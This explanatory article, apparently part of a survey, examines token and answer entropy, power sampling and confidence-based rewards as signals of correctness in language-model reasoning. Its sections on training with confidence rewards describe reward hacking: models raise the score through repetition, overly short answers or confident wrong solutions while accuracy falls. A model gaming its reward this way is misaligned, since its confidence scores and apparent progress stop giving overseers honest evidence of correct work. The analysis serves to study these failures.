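| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 78.5 |
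| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 54.0 |

The model with the lowest entropy was about 12 points less accurate than either 70B model. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the same branching factor, but their accuracy differed by 15 points.

### How post-training narrows the distribution

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example responses and on judgments of which responses are better. Yang and colleagues found that this post-training, which they call alignment tuning, typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of a response, the branching factor could fall by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Halving it lowers entropy by 0.69 nats per token, more than three times the difference between correct and incorrect responses in *REWIND*.

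The size of the reduction depends on the task and the sampling settings. The factor of 2 to 5 comes from sampling at temperature 1 on tasks that included news and story writing. In the table above, where the temperature was 0.6, Llama-3-70B and its instruction-tuned version differ by only 0.03.

In one series of models tested on story writing, fine-tuning on example responses lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Preference training with either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. The stage that causes the larger drop can differ between models. In OLMo-2, it was fine-tuning on examples for the 7B version and DPO for the 13B version.

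Some of this narrowing comes from style. Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama-3-70B write responses, but let the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the beginning of the response, and the branching factor fell quickly after them. The larger model had learned nothing new, so its lower entropy did not indicate greater ability.

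The study does not compare correct with incorrect solutions, so it does not show how post-training changes the gap between their scores. If training halved every score, a correct solution at 0.30 and an incorrect one at 0.40 would fall to 0.15 and 0.20. The AUROC would stay the same, but a rule that rejected solutions above 0.35 would now accept both. If training lowered the entropy of incorrect solutions more than that of correct ones, the AUROC would probably fall.

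Training can make probabilities less trustworthy even when it rewards only correct answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied models trained this way and found that larger drops in entropy were associated with worse calibration. An evaluator should therefore refit any threshold or calibration curve, and remeasure the AUROC, after each stage of training.

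Entropy also tends to fall over the course of a single response, whatever the task. Yang and colleagues observed this even when the prompt was a string of random characters, with no problem to solve. When they replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A decline in token entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model is approaching the right answer.

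### When falling answer entropy goes with correctness

Answer entropy is a more direct measure of progress, because it ignores wording. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, asked when a fall in answer entropy means that the right answer has become more likely. Let $H_k$ be the entropy of the model's distribution over final answers after $k$ steps of reasoning, and let $p^*_k$ be the probability of a correct answer. Their assumption is that

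$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p^*_k}{p^*_{k-1}} \;\middle|\; H_k < H_{k-1}\right] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0.$$

When a step reduces answer entropy, the log-probability of the correct answer rises on average, but this doesn't follow from the definition of entropy. Suppose the answers 204 and 180 each have probability 0.5 before a step, and 0.1 and 0.9 after it. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats whichever answer is correct. The log-probability of the correct answer rises by 0.588 if that answer is 180 and falls by 1.609 if it is 204.

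Testing the assumption directly would take too much computation, so the researchers used a simpler diagnostic. They sampled completions at several points in each trace to estimate the answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer, and computed the correlation between the two along the trace. A positive correlation means the correct answer tended to become more likely as entropy fell.

Sixteen models were tested on GSM8K, the algebra problems from MATH, simple arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the average correlations for the six models tested both before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses.

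| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH algebra, base | MATH algebra, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The tuned version had the higher correlation in all 12 of these comparisons and in 11 of the 12 on the other two datasets. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that pretraining rewards predictable text whether or not it is right, while fine-tuning on correct solutions links the reasoning to correct answers. The correlation also strengthened when they fine-tuned a model in a controlled experiment. The Qwen base models are an exception. Their correlations on GSM8K were already high, perhaps because their pretraining data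 included many worked solutions.

The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B, a model trained to reason at length, are harder to explain. It had the second-highest correlation on GSM8K, 0.80, and the lowest of all sixteen on MATH algebra, −0.77. The researchers attribute weak results on MATH to problems that were too hard for the models, but this model's training focused on such problems.

The limit on response length may be a better explanation. The study assigns the same "null" answer to every completion without a readable answer. If all the completions from an early point in a trace run out of tokens before answering, the estimated entropy and the estimated probability of the correct answer are both zero. If half the completions from a later point finish correctly and the rest still run out of tokens, entropy rises to 0.693 nats while the correct answer becomes more likely. The correlation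 would be negative even though the model was making progress. Base models that often fail to state an answer in the expected format could have the same problem, so some of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning may come from better formatting.

For models with high correlations on GSM8K, answer entropy separated correct from incorrect traces well before the traces ended. But the researchers sampled only one trace per problem, so the correct and incorrect traces came from different problems.

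### Rescoring outputs under one base model

Scoring outputs from different models with the same base model puts them on a common scale. The scores then measure how typical each output is of the base model, rather than how confident the model that generated it was.

Karan and Du rescored three sets of MATH500 solutions under Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first came from ordinary sampling and the second from power sampling, their whole-trace sharpening method, with an exponent of 4. The third came from a version of the model trained on MATH with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

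Solutions from power sampling and GRPO had higher mean log-probability and lower mean token entropy than ordinary samples. The GRPO solutions clustered most tightly at the confident end. Accuracy was 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% with GRPO. The base model already assigned high probability to the GRPO solutions, which supports the view that reinforcement learning often makes a model's existing good solutions more frequent instead of teaching it new ones.

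These plots group solutions by method, not by correctness, so they can't show whether either score separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Pooling solutions from different methods could mislead in the same way as pooling different questions, because an AUROC above 0.5 might reflect only the difference in accuracy between the methods.

In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) also measured both scores under Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Their method adjusts the exponent for each problem instead of fixing it at 4.

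| Method | Mean NLL | Mean token entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling, exponent 4 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive power sampling | 0.042 | 0.086 | 81.4 |

The more accurate method produced less confident solutions on average. The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the adaptive method draws up to 12 solutions and takes a majority vote. In both rows, entropy is about twice mean NLL. Entropy is expected to be higher when raw probabilities are used to score text sampled from a sharpened distribution.

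### What gains from sharpening imply

The accuracy of power sampling contains information about correctness that the plots lack. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance of a correct solution to one problem when the exponent is $\alpha$. Let $\delta(\alpha)$ be the average log-probability of correct traces minus that of incorrect ones, when traces come from the sharpened distribution. Xiao and colleagues prove that

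$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\bigl(1-P(\alpha)\bigr)\,\delta(\alpha).$$

More sharpening therefore helps when correct traces have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones, and hurts when they have a lower one. This result applies to traces for the same question, and uses the summed log-probability of each trace, not the mean per token.

The formula also shows that a small difference can raise accuracy substantially. Dividing both sides by $P(1-P)$ shows that the log-odds of a correct solution rise with the exponent at rate $\delta$. If raising the exponent from 1 to 4 takes accuracy on a problem from 50% to 75%, the odds triple and the log-odds rise by 1.099, so the average $\delta$ over that range is 0.366 nats. Spread over a 600-token solution, that is 0.0006 nats per token, far too little to see in a plot of mean log-probabilities.

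Xiao and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. Accuracy was highest at 16 for one problem, while for others it peaked at intermediate exponents and fell with further sharpening. If the sampling was accurate, incorrect traces for these other problems must have had a higher average log-probability than correct ones at some exponents. The best single exponent, 2, gave an accuracy 13 percentage points below that from choosing the best exponent for each problem. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because there were only 16 solutions per setting.

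Power sampling also seems to use the base model's probabilities better than choosing solutions by mean NLL. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) introduces a version that revises a trace mainly where token entropy jumps, and compares it with best-of-N selection by mean log-probability at a similar token budget. The sampler was more accurate in all six combinations of model and benchmark when best-of-N used ordinary sampling, and in five of six when best-of-N used low-temperature sampling.

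### Training on confidence

If confident solutions are more often correct, training could reward confidence directly. The reward can be negative mean token entropy or the log-probability of the whole trace:

$$R_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t, \qquad R_{\text{trace}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \ln P(y \mid x).$$

Neither reward requires an answer key. Both also apply to long free-form responses, for which majority voting is impractical.

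In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with GRPO and the entropy reward. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward for putting the answer in the required format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | MATH500, format reward | MATH500, entropy reward | GSM8K, format reward | GSM8K, entropy reward |
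|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.0 | 16.8 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 54.8 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.6 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 82.3 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.3 | 88.2 | 95.7 | 96.7 |

On MATH500, every model scored higher when trained with the entropy reward than with the format reward, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. But the researchers trained on the same problems they used for testing, without the answers, so these gains may not carry over to new problems. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training problems, the entropy reward led to higher scores for only three of the six models.

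They also compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging accuracy over five benchmarks. The untrained model scored 50.2%. Random rewards raised this to 52.8%, a self-certainty reward to 55.5%, a reward for agreeing with the majority answer to 55.9%, and the entropy reward to 57.7%. The entropy reward's lead came from the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Without them, the entropy reward averaged 65.4% and the majority reward 65.6%.

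Before training, Prabhudesai and colleagues checked which tokens' entropy correlated most strongly with accuracy. Entropy over the last part of the response correlated much more strongly than entropy over the first part. Entropy over the final answer's tokens alone correlated only weakly, although the paper's introduction singles them out as especially informative. The correlation is probably weak because the preceding reasoning has usually determined the answer, whether right or wrong.

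### Why a rewarded score stops being independent evidence

A confidence score can help indicate whether a solution is correct when solutions haven't been selected for their scores. Training a model to increase the score can make it less informative, because the training reinforces anything that raises the score, including repetition and predictable mistakes. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, confidence and accuracy rose together during training. Because the training was designed to raise confidence, only the accuracy figures are evidence of better reasoning.

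The trace reward shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a fixed base model computes the reward, and training subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that model. The best possible distribution under this objective is proportional to

$$P(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

This is the target distribution of power sampling, with an exponent of 4 when $\beta = 1/3$. The training therefore helps or hurts on the same problems as power sampling. If a second round uses the trained model as its base model, the exponent relative to the original model becomes 16.

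In the earlier example, one trace with probability 0.4 ended in 180, and three with probability 0.2 each ended in 204. One round of this training would raise the share of traces ending in 180 from 40% to 84%, and a second would raise it above 99.99%. If 204 is correct, accuracy would fall from 60% to 16% and then almost to zero, even as the average reward rose with each round.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards that require no answer key, tuning the settings separately for each. Training eventually collapsed with all five. The reward based on the product of token probabilities led to overly short answers, while the two based on average entropy led to repetition. Sums and means have the same weaknesses when used as confidence scores, but training makes these weaknesses much worse by producing solutions that exploit them.

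An entropy reward can improve a model early in training and still lead to collapse later. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for the reward to be informative: the model must already assign a useful share of its probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. Both conditions can hold at the start, but training can then weaken the correlation. The survey warns that continued training may cause overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning.

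### Entropy without regard to validity

A more basic objection is that entropy treats correct and incorrect solutions alike. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, raise it against the opposite practice of rewarding high entropy to encourage exploration. A model that has 100 equally likely correct solutions and one that has 100 equally likely wrong ones both have a sequence entropy of 4.6 nats. Their alternative, effective entropy, counts only correct traces:

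$$-\sum_{y} r(y)\,P(y \mid x)\ln P(y \mid x),$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 if the trace is correct and 0 otherwise. The first model still scores 4.6 nats, but the second scores zero. Adding this quantity to a reward for correct answers improved average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for both models they trained.

Similarly, *ERR+* rewards falling entropy only when the final answer is correct, so the model can't get the bonus for a confident wrong solution. It adds up the drops in token entropy during the reasoning and divides the total by the logarithm of the reasoning's length, so that a longer trace can't receive a large bonus by accumulating small drops.

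Both methods need an answer key during training, so they lose the main advantage of rewarding confidence alone. Neither guarantees that the resulting scores will identify correct answers to new problems, because a model that has learned to become confident quickly may do so in incorrect solutions too.
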